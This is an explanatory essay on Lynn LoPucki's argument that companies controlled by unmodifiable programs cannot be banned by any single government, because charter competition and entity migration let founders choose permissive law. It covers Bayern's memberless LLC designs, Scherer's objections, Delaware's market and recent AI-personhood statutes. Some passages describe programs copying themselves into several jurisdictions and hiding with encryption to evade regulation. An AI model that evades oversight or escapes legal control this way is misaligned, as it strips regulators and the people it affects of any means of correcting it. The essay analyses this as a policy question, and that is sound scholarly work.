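# Lynn LoPucki on charter competition and why bans on algorithmic entities would fail

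## What does LoPucki argue, and what is an algorithmic entity?

Lynn LoPucki, a scholar of bankruptcy and business law, argues that no single government can stop computer programs from controlling companies. A ban by one government would achieve little, because people could form such a company under another government's law and still run it almost anywhere. LoPucki made this argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, while a professor at the UCLA School of Law. *Algorithmic Entities* argues that a program can already control a company lawfully, and that governments compete to sell company charters, which pushes them to deregulate. LoPucki also made the point about competition in *Corporate Charter Competition* (2018).

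### Entities, charters and three principles

A legal entity is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies are legal entities, but ships, animals, trademarks and computer programs are not. The law treats a program as property, so it cannot own anything, and its decisions do not legally bind anyone.

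A charter is the government grant that creates a company. The company may be a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose rules come largely from a private contract called the operating agreement. The state or country that grants the charter is the company's formation jurisdiction. Any other place where the company does business is a host jurisdiction.

American courts decide whose company law applies by using the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the jurisdiction where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its directors, officers and owners, wherever it operates. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court described this as a principle that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. The doctrine can lead a court to set aside its own state's rules. A Delaware statute bars a subsidiary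 from voting the shares it holds in its parent company. Such voting would let an existing board entrench itself. But in 1987, in a case LoPucki cites, the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote its shares in a Panamanian parent because Panama's law allowed it.

Wherever a company is formed, the jurisdictions where it does business can still regulate what it does there, and people it injures can sue. Many scholars therefore regard the choice of where to form a company as a private matter among people who joined it voluntarily. LoPucki objects that the choice also affects outsiders, because entity law determines who or what may control a company, how much governments know about it, and how well they can police it.

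The argument rests on three principles. An entity may form anywhere, wherever it operates. It may then do business in virtually any other jurisdiction, usually after filing some papers and paying a fee. Even there, it remains subject to the entity law of the place where it formed. A company's founders can therefore choose the entity law of almost any jurisdiction in the world. LoPucki regards these as principles of the system, deeper than any one legal rule, that shape constitutions, treaties and ordinary commerce.

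### The definition

LoPucki calls an entity "algorithmic" if a program controls it, meaning that the program makes the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program, but must no longer be able to modify it.

The condition about modification excludes most businesses that people now call AI-run. A trading firm whose software places every order is not an algorithmic entity if its owners can rewrite the software or switch it off. IBM's question-answering system Watson, one of LoPucki's examples, belonged to a company that people ran. An entity can also have no owners and still not be algorithmic. Some nonprofit corporations have no members, and their boards choose their own successors, but those boards consist of people.

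An algorithmic entity can still hire staff, retain lawyers and send someone to open a bank account. LoPucki even includes companies with human directors, provided that the directors follow the program's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control it. The law almost everywhere requires directors to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but LoPucki notes that offshore centres have a thriving trade in "nominee" directors who do as their clients tell them, and that the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. So "without human participation" has to mean that no human has power over the decisions, because otherwise companies with nominee directors would not qualify.

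The program does not need to be clever. LoPucki thought that a computer costing a few hundred dollars could run a simple business, though a simple program would fail once circumstances changed. The entity gives the program an identity. Without one, it might extort a ransom and collect it in bitcoin, but it could not lease a building, open a bank account or go to court to enforce a contract.

LoPucki lists several motives for launching a business and then giving up both ownership and control. A donor might trust a program to follow instructions more faithfully than a charity's trustees would. Others might want to benefit a person or cause, finance terrorism, or see whether the arrangement works. A founder might also hope to escape liability for what the program later does, since prosecutors would struggle to prove that the founder intended a crime the program chose on its own.

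### Does the law already allow it?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, laid the legal groundwork. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) observed that digital currency lets software earn and spend money without a bank account in a person's name. One example was a program that runs a network of vending machines, pays people in bitcoin to stock them and checks that they have done the work. The program lacked legal standing, but Bayern thought an LLC could supply it, because an operating agreement can attach legal consequences to software's output if a court can verify that output. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) pointed out that businesses already do something similar when they pay their owners by formulas that no human works through.

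That gives software legal effect but not independence, because an LLC's members (its owners) can amend the operating agreement. Bayern's solution was an LLC with no members left. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace, because the act lists the rules an agreement may not change and the 90-day rule is not among them. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

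A footnote in Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), a version of which appeared in 2015, describes an arrangement that avoids the question of whether an LLC can exist without members. Two LLCs are each the only member of the other, and their operating agreements both defer to the same program. Each company has the one member that the statute requires, but no human belongs to either. LoPucki, who calls the pair a "dyad", doubted Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes but concluded that the dyad probably works under the LLC law of all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

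Bayern had thought that an algorithm could not control an ordinary corporation, because corporation statutes require boards made up of natural persons. LoPucki disagreed. Delaware's statute requires a board of directors unless the statute itself or the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter.

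This is decent evidence for a narrow point. Delaware's filing office accepted a corporation with another company in place of its directors, and several corporate law scholars read the statute as LoPucki does. But LoPucki does not report that a program controlled either BA 230 company, that the corporation did any business, or that a judge had to rule on the arrangement in a lawsuit. BA 230 also did not test LoPucki's further claims, which come from reading statutes. LoPucki describes two corporations that manage each other under one program, extends the reasoning to partnerships, and concludes that programs can lawfully control a large majority of the entity types in most countries.

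### Scherer's objection

Matthew Scherer, who writes on law and AI, argued in blog posts in 2017 that an LLC can exist without members only for a short time. He expanded the argument in a 2018 article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so on his reading an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also reads the uniform act as presupposing members or managers who run the company. More broadly, he argued that courts would reject a company with nobody in it as absurd because it is so far from what legislatures intended.

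Bayern (2019) answered the points about wording in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute describes when an LLC with no members may continue. Virginia allows an LLC to be formed without members and sets no default deadline for adding them. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

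Bayern seems to have the better case on the wording, because a general definition is a weak reason to ignore a specific section that contradicts it. The Virginia example gives him only limited support, though. Laws of that kind serve "shelf" companies, which wait for their future owners, and Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that a program actually operates. A judge could accept shelf companies without accepting companies run by programs.

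Bayern answered the charge of absurdity by asking how a case would ever reach court. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours learn about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong. If a court dissolved the company, it would have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. Bayern also doubted that judges could draw a workable line. An LLC might have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree to any change, so it would have many human members but no practical human control. By Bayern's account, Scherer appears to accept that courts could do little about such arrangements in practice.

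Bayern cites no decision in which a court upheld an LLC that a program controlled, so both the absurdity argument and the reply to it remain predictions about how judges would rule. Scherer has the heavier burden, because he needs the courts of every state to agree, while Bayern needs only one state. The internal affairs doctrine would lead the other states to defer to that state's law, although Bayern grants that legislatures could repeal the provisions in question. LoPucki relies even less on the statutes than Bayern's original design did, since the paired companies both have members. The argument from absurdity might still apply to those companies, but Scherer's argument from definitions does not obviously do so.

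LoPucki nonetheless overstated the agreement among lawyers. In *Algorithmic entities*, a short piece for the legal newspaper *Daily Journal*, LoPucki (2018) wrote that legal scholars agree that anyone may lawfully put a program in control of a corporation, although the law review article had already cited Scherer's doubts. Legislation has since moved somewhat in Bayern's direction. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, Bayern (2021) described new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming as almost safe harbours for these techniques.

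### Why LoPucki thinks these entities dangerous

Bayern and LoPucki largely agree that the law permits algorithmic entities, but disagree about whether that is a cause for concern. LoPucki thinks them more dangerous than AI in the hands of a human-run company, because almost any human controller would stop short of utter ruthlessness, while a program has no sympathy unless someone builds it in. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure, but a program risks only the resources it spends. A program is also easy to copy, since that takes only a new company and a duplicate of the software. A human-run business must either recruit another trustworthy controller or leave the same person in charge of every copy, which gives a court grounds to treat them all as one. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban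 algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one would survive on average, and if the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65 per cent. Bayern saw few systematic drawbacks and favoured experiment, because a program can already do nearly as much through a single willing person.

If that willing person is an owner who can overrule the program, the police can arrest them and a court can order them to stop it. If the owners are a thousand figureheads who cannot in practice change anything, neither step would stop the program, and the company comes close to meeting LoPucki's own definition of an algorithmic entity. Bayern's comparison therefore makes algorithmic entities look less novel but also harder to ban, since a ban would have to cover companies that have human members on paper.

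## Why would governments that compete to sell charters stop regulating?

A ban on companies run by programs would be a rule of entity law, and LoPucki argues that competition makes restrictive entity law very hard to sustain. *Corporate Charter Competition* bases this argument on American public companies, whose shares trade on an exchange. Such a company may form in any state and keep that state's law wherever it operates, so the states in effect sell company law to these companies.

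### How the competition works

Managers first choose a formation state. They can later change the formation jurisdiction, which is called entity migration, without moving any offices or employees. Legislatures decide what law to offer, and courts interpret and apply it. LoPucki describes a loop in which companies pick the states that regulate them least, and states cut regulation to attract companies. This can happen even if no legislator wants weak company law, because legislators only need to notice where companies go.

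A few states compete for filing fees and franchise tax, the annual tax a corporation pays to keep its charter. Most, according to LoPucki, hope to attract offices and jobs by looking friendly to business, and permissive company law is one way to look friendly.

Delaware's courts set it apart from other states that sell charters. LoPucki argues that the state has deliberately left its corporation statute almost entirely indeterminate so that specialist judges can make the law case by case and fit it to the needs of the state and its corporate customers.

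LoPucki measured the outcome of charter competition by asking how many public companies each state would have if every company had to form in the state where it had its headquarters. Delaware had 3,879 more than it would have had under that rule, or 55 per cent of the 7,061 companies. California had the headquarters of 1,210 companies but had chartered only 112.

California nonetheless accepts this, though it applies some of its own company law to certain companies chartered elsewhere. This fits LoPucki's account of what states want. A state that fought for its lost charters would gain little revenue and would look hostile to business. The managers it annoyed might move their offices as well, and a state has far more at stake in offices than in charters.

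Delaware's stake is in the charters themselves, which supplied 27 per cent of its budget in 2004. The share has hardly changed since. In a Newsday column, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), Justin Fox of Bloomberg Opinion puts it at 26.6 per cent of net state revenue in the year to June 2026, counting franchise tax and the similar fees that LLCs and limited partnerships pay. Bouthier (2026) gives a higher figure in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, more than a third of the operating budget. Part of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. DEFAC (2026), the council that makes Delaware's official revenue forecasts, estimated in May that the taxes and fees Fox counts would yield $1.89 billion net for the year, and listed another $185 million of business entity fees separately. Adding those would raise Fox's share to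 about 29 per cent.

### Top, bottom or deregulation

Critics have long called this competition a race to the bottom. Verstein (2025), in *The Corporate Census*, quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who complained in 1933 that states eager for revenue had removed safeguards from their corporation laws. The law professor William Cary made the same criticism of Delaware in 1974. In this view, states write laws that please managers, who choose where to incorporate, and those laws harm shareholders.

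Roberta Romano of Yale Law School gave the best-known reply in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). If managers choose a state whose law lets them exploit shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares. Raising money then becomes more expensive, and the company becomes an easier target for a takeover, in which the managers could lose their jobs. Managers therefore have reason to choose law that shareholders value, and states have reason to supply it. Romano also thought Delaware's dependence on charter revenue made it trustworthy. She wrote in 1985 that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers", a passage that Newsday quotes.

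LoPucki thinks that states delegate power to managers and leave them to reach a balance with shareholders through what LoPucki calls implicit contracting: roughly, investors accept the managers' terms by buying the shares. Both camps, by contrast, assume that states strike the balance themselves and ask whether it is the right one. A legislature can delegate without any expertise in company law. LoPucki describes the competition as a system "capable of generating only one result: deregulation", rather than as a race to the top or the bottom, because whether shareholders end up better or worse off is a separate question.

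Competition for charters can preserve some limits on managers, much as Romano argued. In *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, Eldar and Magnolfi modelled where firms incorporated between 1995 and 2013. They found that most firms disliked laws that shield managers, such as anti-takeover statutes and protection of officers from liability. Nevada, which offers a great deal of such protection, grew as a place to incorporate because small firms liked it. But Eldar and Magnolfi estimated that Delaware would lose a significant share of the market if it followed Nevada.

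But her argument is not very reassuring about algorithmic entities. It depends on investors who study the law a company is formed under and pay less for the shares if they dislike it. An entity that a program controls may have no outside investors, or no owners at all. Law that suits shareholders can also be bad for the people a company injures, because they have no say in where it forms.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that most states do not compete for charters, because no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering firms. Anderson (2018), in *The Delaware Trap*, thought that meaningful competition had largely ended because companies in Delaware stay there, as their managers and shareholders can agree on few alternatives.

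LoPucki answered that states other than Delaware and the companies' home states had captured 19 per cent of the public-company market, more than double most earlier counts. That weakens the view that Delaware competes only with home states, but a charter in a third state does not prove that the state competed for it. The company might have incorporated in what was then its home state and later moved its headquarters. LoPucki's point about motive is a better reply, because a state that wants to look friendly to business may loosen its law even if charters earn it almost nothing.

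LoPucki also thinks voters cannot reverse the process, because the voters of one state control only their own state's law. If they make it stricter, companies can move their charters elsewhere, pay their fees there, and keep doing business in the state under the other government's law. Congress could replace state company law with federal law, but LoPucki thinks ending the competition is nearly impossible politically.

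The usual example is New Jersey, which was the leading chartering state until 1913, when a reforming legislature imposed tough restrictions on corporations. According to the standard history, companies promptly left for Delaware and did not come back, even though New Jersey repealed the restrictions in 1917. Verstein (2025), in *A New Census of Corporations*, tested that story on more than 100 million filings. Incorporations in New Jersey dipped in 1913, but the state seems to have regained business after the repeal, and Delaware's share did not overtake New Jersey's until the 1980s. A state that regulates may therefore lose less business than legislators fear. New Jersey's legislators still repealed the restrictions after four years, as LoPucki's account would predict.

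### The precedent in the bankruptcy courts

LoPucki had already studied a similar competition among judges in *Courting Failure* (2005), which is about how large companies in bankruptcy forum shop, or choose the court they expect to be most favourable. American law lets a company file where it was formed, where it has its main office or assets, or where an affiliate already has a case. Bankruptcy law is federal and formally the same everywhere, so a court that wants more cases can compete only by applying the same statute in a more attractive way.

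Delaware's bankruptcy court handled few large cases in the 1980s, but in 1996 it handled 87 per cent of the large public companies that filed for bankruptcy. LoPucki and colleagues followed companies that had emerged from reorganisation between 1991 and 1996. Within five years, 42 per cent of those reorganised in Delaware had filed for bankruptcy again, compared with 19 per cent of those reorganised in New York and 4 per cent elsewhere.

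LoPucki inferred that judges who wanted large cases had to please the people who chose the court: managers, their lawyers and the lenders who financed the bankruptcy. These judges approved plans quickly and asked too few questions about whether the company would survive. Courts in other cities then adopted similar practices to win cases back. LoPucki called this corruption, meaning that competition had distorted the judges' decisions, not that anyone took bribes.

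Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, replied in *Is Forum Shopping Corrupting America's Bankruptcy Courts?* (2006) that competition can also make courts faster and more expert, and that LoPucki had not shown that the harm outweighed the benefit. Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel, in *An Efficiency-Based Explanation for Current Corporate Reorganization Practice* (2006), argued that many of the practices LoPucki blamed on competition can be explained by their efficiency, and stressed creditors' growing influence over bankrupt companies.

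The refiling figures are striking, but they are not enough on their own to show that the courts caused the failures. They come from fewer than 100 companies, about a quarter of them reorganised in Delaware, and the companies chose their courts. LoPucki's argument about charters relies most on another part of the precedent, the movement of large cases to the courts that companies preferred, which the critics do not really dispute.

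Congress could have ended most bankruptcy forum shopping by amending one section of federal law. Senator John Cornyn of Texas introduced a bill to do so in 2005, but it failed, as did similar bills in 2018 and 2021. In *Chapter 11's Descent into Lawlessness* (2022), LoPucki concluded that the competition had worsened and that courts were disregarding requirements of the bankruptcy code to attract cases.

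### Departures from Delaware since 2024

Recent events have tested these theories. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a $56 billion pay package Tesla had awarded its chief executive, Elon Musk, though the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. Three weeks after the first ruling, another Delaware judge limited the power a company can give a favoured shareholder by contract. Musk moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas, and lawyers began to talk of "DExit", the departure of companies from Delaware.

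Delaware's legislature reversed the second ruling within months. In March 2025 it passed Senate Bill 21, which makes it easier for a controlling shareholder to protect deals with the company from lawsuits and limits which internal records other shareholders can demand. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026, as the law firm Foley & Lardner reported. Texas and Nevada have set up specialist business courts and passed laws that give directors broader protection, according to Legal 500's *“DExit” in Review*.

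Kahan and Kamar's claim looks weaker after this, though they were right about the revenue. Newsday notes that Texas does not list the revenue from companies that incorporate there, and that it is probably a tiny part of the state's budget. Texas competes anyway, as LoPucki said a state might. Companies also consider the law a state offers. In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt reviewed the proposals to move that came to a shareholder vote in the second half of 2025. Of those from existing companies, 81 per cent cited the legal environment as a reason.

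The number of large companies leaving Delaware is still small. *DExit Trends* (2026), by the economic consulting firm Analysis Group, counts 12 larger public companies that left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. In June, Dell's shareholders also approved a move to Texas, with 97 per cent in favour (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). That vote is weak evidence of what outside investors want, because the founder, Michael Dell, holds a large share of the votes. New companies still favour Delaware. Its share of sizeable companies going public fell to 77 per cent in 2025, then rose to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026, although the largest of them, SpaceX, had its charter from Texas.

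Figures for new corporations of all kinds point the same way. Verstein (2026), in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, found that about 30 per cent more corporations formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, while the national total stayed flat. The rise began before Delaware announced Senate Bill 21, which loosened its law, so it is not clear evidence for LoPucki's argument. Verstein leaves the cause open.

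LoPucki predicted in 2018 that Delaware's dominance was at high risk because its reliance on judges was failing. He was half right, since judges' decisions did set off the crisis, but Delaware remained dominant, and its legislature stepped in when companies objected to the decisions. The direction of the change fits LoPucki's theory well. Two judges of the same Delaware court restrained powerful insiders, some companies threatened to leave, and within 14 months the legislature had removed much of the restraint. Romano's supporters could answer that the rulings had upset sensible market practice and that Delaware repaired the damage. The departures alone don't show whether shareholders gained.

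In November 2026, Texas voters elected a Democratic governor and replaced all three judges on the appeals court that hears business cases. Newsday reports that the new governor will be able to choose the judges of the state's business court in 2028. LoPucki's phrase "beyond democratic control" therefore overstates the case, since voters can change the courts that interpret company law. But they cannot make companies stay in Texas. Fox expects the election result to strengthen Delaware, whose dependence on charter revenue gives companies an assurance that Texas cannot match.

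### Do private companies shop for law?

LoPucki limited the study to public companies because competition is strongest among them and nearly all the research is about them. Algorithmic entities would mostly be private, like the LLCs in Bayern's designs. Verstein points out that 99.99 per cent of companies are not public, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from a tiny, unusual group.

Most private companies do not seem to shop for charters. In *The Incorporation Choices of Privately Held Corporations*, Dammann and Schündeln (2011) found that a majority formed in the state where they mainly did business. Only about half of the corporations with at least 1,000 employees did so, and more than half of the other large ones chose Delaware. In *Where Are Limited Liability Companies Formed?*, Dammann and Schündeln (2012) found a similar pattern in a sample of almost 20,000 LLCs. Most formed in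 their home state, and larger ones were more likely to form elsewhere, usually in Delaware.

Law affects where companies form when they look outside their home state, but they do not always choose less regulation. Dammann and Schündeln found that private corporations tended to avoid states with especially generous protection for minority shareholders, as LoPucki would expect, but that LLCs tended to avoid states where such protection was lax. Both were more likely to form elsewhere if courts in their home state readily "pierced the veil", making owners pay a company's debts. This last finding matters more for algorithmic entities because it concerns creditors, and it suggests that some private companies look for law that protects owners from them.

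Delaware also matters less to private companies than to public ones. By Verstein's count, its corporation law is only the fifth or sixth most used in the country, and its share of LLCs is smaller still. The uniform LLC act, whose 90-day rule Bayern and Scherer disputed, governs almost half of all LLCs. But Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Delaware for Small Fry*, noted that LLC statutes vary significantly from state to state and that legislatures had changed them rapidly over the previous twenty years.

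Delaware has a financial interest in private entities. Verstein attributes about two thirds of its charter revenue to private companies. DEFAC expected receipts from LLCs and limited partnerships to rise by 10 per cent in the year to June 2026, to $575 million, while corporate franchise tax rose by 1 per cent. WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time* reports that the state gained more than 130,000 LLCs and limited partnerships over the previous calendar year, compared with 24,000 corporations.

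But each LLC pays only a flat $300 a year, whereas the largest corporations pay $250,000, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data*. Those 130,000 new entities would bring in about as much as 156 of the largest corporations. A thousand algorithmic LLCs would bring in $300,000, too little to give a legislature much reason to court them. Legislatures have a stronger incentive to leave a flexible statute alone, because an effective ban would require someone to check who really controls each company. Delaware has 2.2 million entities on its register, and the check would be a nuisance for nearly all of them.

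None of these studies covered founders who wanted a program in control. An ordinary small business forms at home because it needs nothing unusual from the law and a distant charter adds cost and trouble. A founder who needed a particular rule would have a reason to shop for a charter elsewhere, so the averages are weak evidence of where such a founder would go.

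## Why would a ban in one state or country fail?

Bayern wrote that if legislatures disliked the idea of programs running companies, "they can easily amend the LLC acts to prevent it". LoPucki pointed out that Bayern had not suggested what the amendment would say, and argued that a legislature would not pass a ban because the state would lose charter sales and look unfriendly to business. Even if a ban passed, it would change little, because people who wanted such a company would buy its charter from another government.

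Whether a state would pass a ban and whether the ban would work are separate questions. A state that earns almost nothing from charters might pass a ban that has no effect, and a ban might work well in a state whose legislators are afraid to try it. Legislatures' votes are evidence about whether a ban would pass. Whether it would work depends on how easily companies can change the law that governs them, and on what a government can do to a company that another government chartered.

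### How a company changes its governing law

Founders who expect a ban can form their company elsewhere. An existing company needs entity migration, and LoPucki describes four ways to do it.

In a sale of assets, the company transfers its assets to a new company in the destination jurisdiction and then dissolves. This works between most jurisdictions and may leave no public record, but it can trigger taxes, and some assets are hard to transfer. In a merger, the old company merges into a new one in the destination. The law of both places must permit this, as it does in virtually every American state. In a conversion, the same company files papers in the new jurisdiction and continues under that jurisdiction's law. In a domestication, as LoPucki uses the word, a company becomes a local company in a second jurisdiction while it still exists under its original law. Delaware and Nevada allow this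 for companies from outside the United States. If the original country turns hostile, the company can give up its registration there and continue under the American one.

LoPucki surveyed whether such moves are allowed in the Cayman Islands, the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Japan, India, Switzerland and a free-trade zone in Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. None offered domestication, but six offered at least one other way in and one way out. China and Japan offered no way in or out. LoPucki thought those two countries use company law to control foreign investment, not to raise revenue or attract capital.

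LoPucki inferred from eight jurisdictions that probably most jurisdictions in the world permit this kind of shopping for law and try to make it easy, but eight is too small a sample to support that. Six of the eight counted as open. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 35 and 97 per cent, and LoPucki presented the eight as representative, not random. Ras Al Khaimah counts as open only because its rules do not forbid a sale of assets. The British and German merger rules covered only European countries and treaty partners. Those rules were based on European Union law, and Britain has since left the Union.

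Despite these doubts, a ban in one place could still fail, because a company can escape it even if most jurisdictions are not open to it. The company needs only its present jurisdiction to let it leave and one suitable jurisdiction to let it in. Finding a suitable one is harder. Five of the eight places required a company to have human representatives and Britain required at least one human director, which leaves only the Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah with no such requirement. LoPucki thought that outside China and Switzerland these people could be hired to follow the program's instructions. Bayern, Burri and colleagues also found, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), that most countries' company law was less open-ended than American LLC statutes. Good refuges abroad are therefore probably scarcer than the survey's figure suggests. For a company facing a ban in one American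 state, though, the obvious place to go is another state.

### How many governments have to agree?

LoPucki's example of ten jurisdictions, each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities, shows how hard it is to ban them everywhere. On average, one of the ten would not ban them, but the chance that at least one would not depends on whether the governments decide separately or together.

The 65 per cent chance of at least one refuge assumes that the ten jurisdictions decide independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. The chance that all ten ban them is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If all ten follow one common decision, the chance of a refuge falls to 10 per cent. The average number of refuges is still one, because there is a 10 per cent chance of ten refuges and a 90 per cent chance of none.

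Coordination would therefore help far more than extra persuasion. If the ten governments acted independently, each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to adopt the ban to bring the chance of a refuge down to 10 per cent. The actual number of governments is much larger, since LoPucki counts hundreds of national and local governments that compete to sell charters. With 200 independent governments, each 99 per cent likely to adopt the ban, the chance that at least one does not is about 87 per cent.

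Assuming that governments decide independently may be too generous to a ban. As more governments adopt one, the holdouts face fewer rivals for the business it displaces, so the reward for holding out grows. A treaty would have to overcome that incentive in every country that signed it, and countries that did not sign would benefit from the others' restraint. Congress could decide for all fifty states, but companies could still form abroad.

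### What can a host jurisdiction do?

A government can have power over a company it did not charter. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets within its borders, so a company with local property remains in practice subject to local regulation. A government can also require companies to follow its rules as a condition of doing business. An American state may exclude companies from elsewhere, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce.

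Governments seldom use these powers to regulate how an outside company is run. American states generally ask such a company to identify itself, appoint someone to receive legal papers and pay a fee. California goes further by applying parts of its own company law to companies based mainly in the state, and LoPucki cites similar rules in Japan and India. Several European countries follow the "real seat" doctrine, which requires a business to incorporate in the country where it has its central administration. If it incorporates elsewhere, the country where it has its central administration treats it as unincorporated.

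European Union law has greatly weakened the real seat doctrine. In the leading case, *Centros* (1999), a company formed in Britain did no business there and wanted to operate entirely through a Danish branch, which would let it avoid Denmark's stricter minimum capital rules. The Danish authorities refused to register the branch. The European Court of Justice held that the refusal violated freedom of establishment, the right of a company from one member state to do business in another. LoPucki adds that a 1954 treaty probably gives Delaware companies much the same right in Germany, and that a company without such protection could acquire it by migrating to a country that has it.

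California's rule covers matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors. LoPucki replies that these hardly matter when a program is in control, because any shareholders or directors would be nominees who follow the program's instructions. Delaware law would still determine what a Delaware company has to disclose about its beneficial owners.

This is a good reply to existing rules, which legislatures wrote mainly to protect shareholders and creditors, but it does not rule out a better rule from a host jurisdiction. Suppose California required every company doing business there, wherever formed, to have a human with the power to overrule its software. An algorithmic entity could not comply without ceasing to be one. *Centros* would not block such a rule in America. It also would not obviously stop the European Union from adopting one for all its members, since the case concerned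 a barrier that one member had imposed on companies from another.

A California law of this kind would end up in court. LoPucki notes that the Delaware Supreme Court considers the internal affairs doctrine a constitutional requirement, and that the US Supreme Court has come close to saying so. But the boundary of a company's "internal" affairs is uncertain, as Manesh argued in *The Contested Edges of Internal Affairs* (2020). In 2018 California required public corporations with headquarters in the state to put women on their boards, even if they had formed elsewhere, and several other states considered similar bills. Manesh thought states could keep contesting Delaware's view of the boundary in this way. A Los Angeles judge struck down the California law in 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which doesn't depend on where a company forms.

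Courts could also loosen the internal affairs doctrine themselves. Sterk (2026) argues in *Internal Affairs Revisited* that they should treat it as a standard instead of a fixed rule. They would normally defer to the state of incorporation, but would consider applying another state's law if a company had reincorporated, had incorporated abroad, or operated in only one state while incorporated in another. A company that moved its charter to avoid a ban would fit that description well. However, Sterk wants courts to consider policies that protect shareholders, and an algorithmic entity may have no shareholders. A court would have to extend the argument to the general public, and somebody would first have to bring a case.

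Even a well-written host law would be enforceable only where a company had property or business to lose. California could keep an algorithmic entity from owning a warehouse in Fresno, but it could do much less about one that sold a service online, kept its money abroad and rented computers in another country. Officials would also need to find out that a program controlled the company, which makes ownership disclosure important.

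Whether a ban by one government fails therefore depends on its purpose. LoPucki is right that no single government can stop these companies from existing. But a government with a large market could probably make it hard for them to do business openly there. LoPucki dismisses that possibility too quickly by considering only the rules already in force.

### The four changes LoPucki thought necessary

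LoPucki listed four changes in the law that it would take to prevent algorithmic entities, or to control them once they existed:

1. Governments would regulate artificial general intelligence directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and verifying that developers had installed them.
2. They would prohibit algorithmic control of legal entities.
3. They would require every entity to reveal its beneficial owners.
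4. They would automate international cooperation so that investigators could trace money across borders in real time, which would mean changing treaties.

LoPucki thought these changes would be difficult or impossible to make in time. Limits on programming could weaken a country's weapons or slow its research, so people with no interest in company law would also oppose them. If algorithmic entities were already profitable by then, they could help fund the opposition, because American corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on elections.

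LoPucki acknowledges that governments might succeed in regulating algorithms directly, but assumes that they will not. A capable program could try to evade regulation by keeping copies of itself in several countries and hiding with encryption, and the article does not attempt the technical analysis needed to predict whether governments would succeed anyway. If they did, charter competition would matter much less, because a rule about a program applies whichever company the program runs and wherever that company is chartered. The article therefore supports only the conclusion that company law cannot keep programs from controlling companies if nothing else restrains the programs, which is narrower than some of its language suggests.

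### What have legislatures done since 2018?

Four American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills of this type in twelve states by September 2026. Public discussion of the Idaho bill, which predated ChatGPT, was mostly about the environment and animal rights.

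Idaho's statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It does not change the status of companies that state law recognised before July 2022. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person. The word "person" in Tennessee's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software or machines, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

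These laws address personhood but not algorithmic control. An algorithmic entity does not need its program to be a person, because the company is the person and the program is its property. Tennessee's definition would stop a program from being a member of an LLC in its own name, but in Bayern's paired companies each company is the other's member. Tennessee's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, kept companies within the definition of a person. AI Frontiers also says the laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation, so setting up one run by AI agents might be possible. A Utah judge might hold that chartering such a company amounts to recognising the program's personhood, but the law's wording gives that reading little support.

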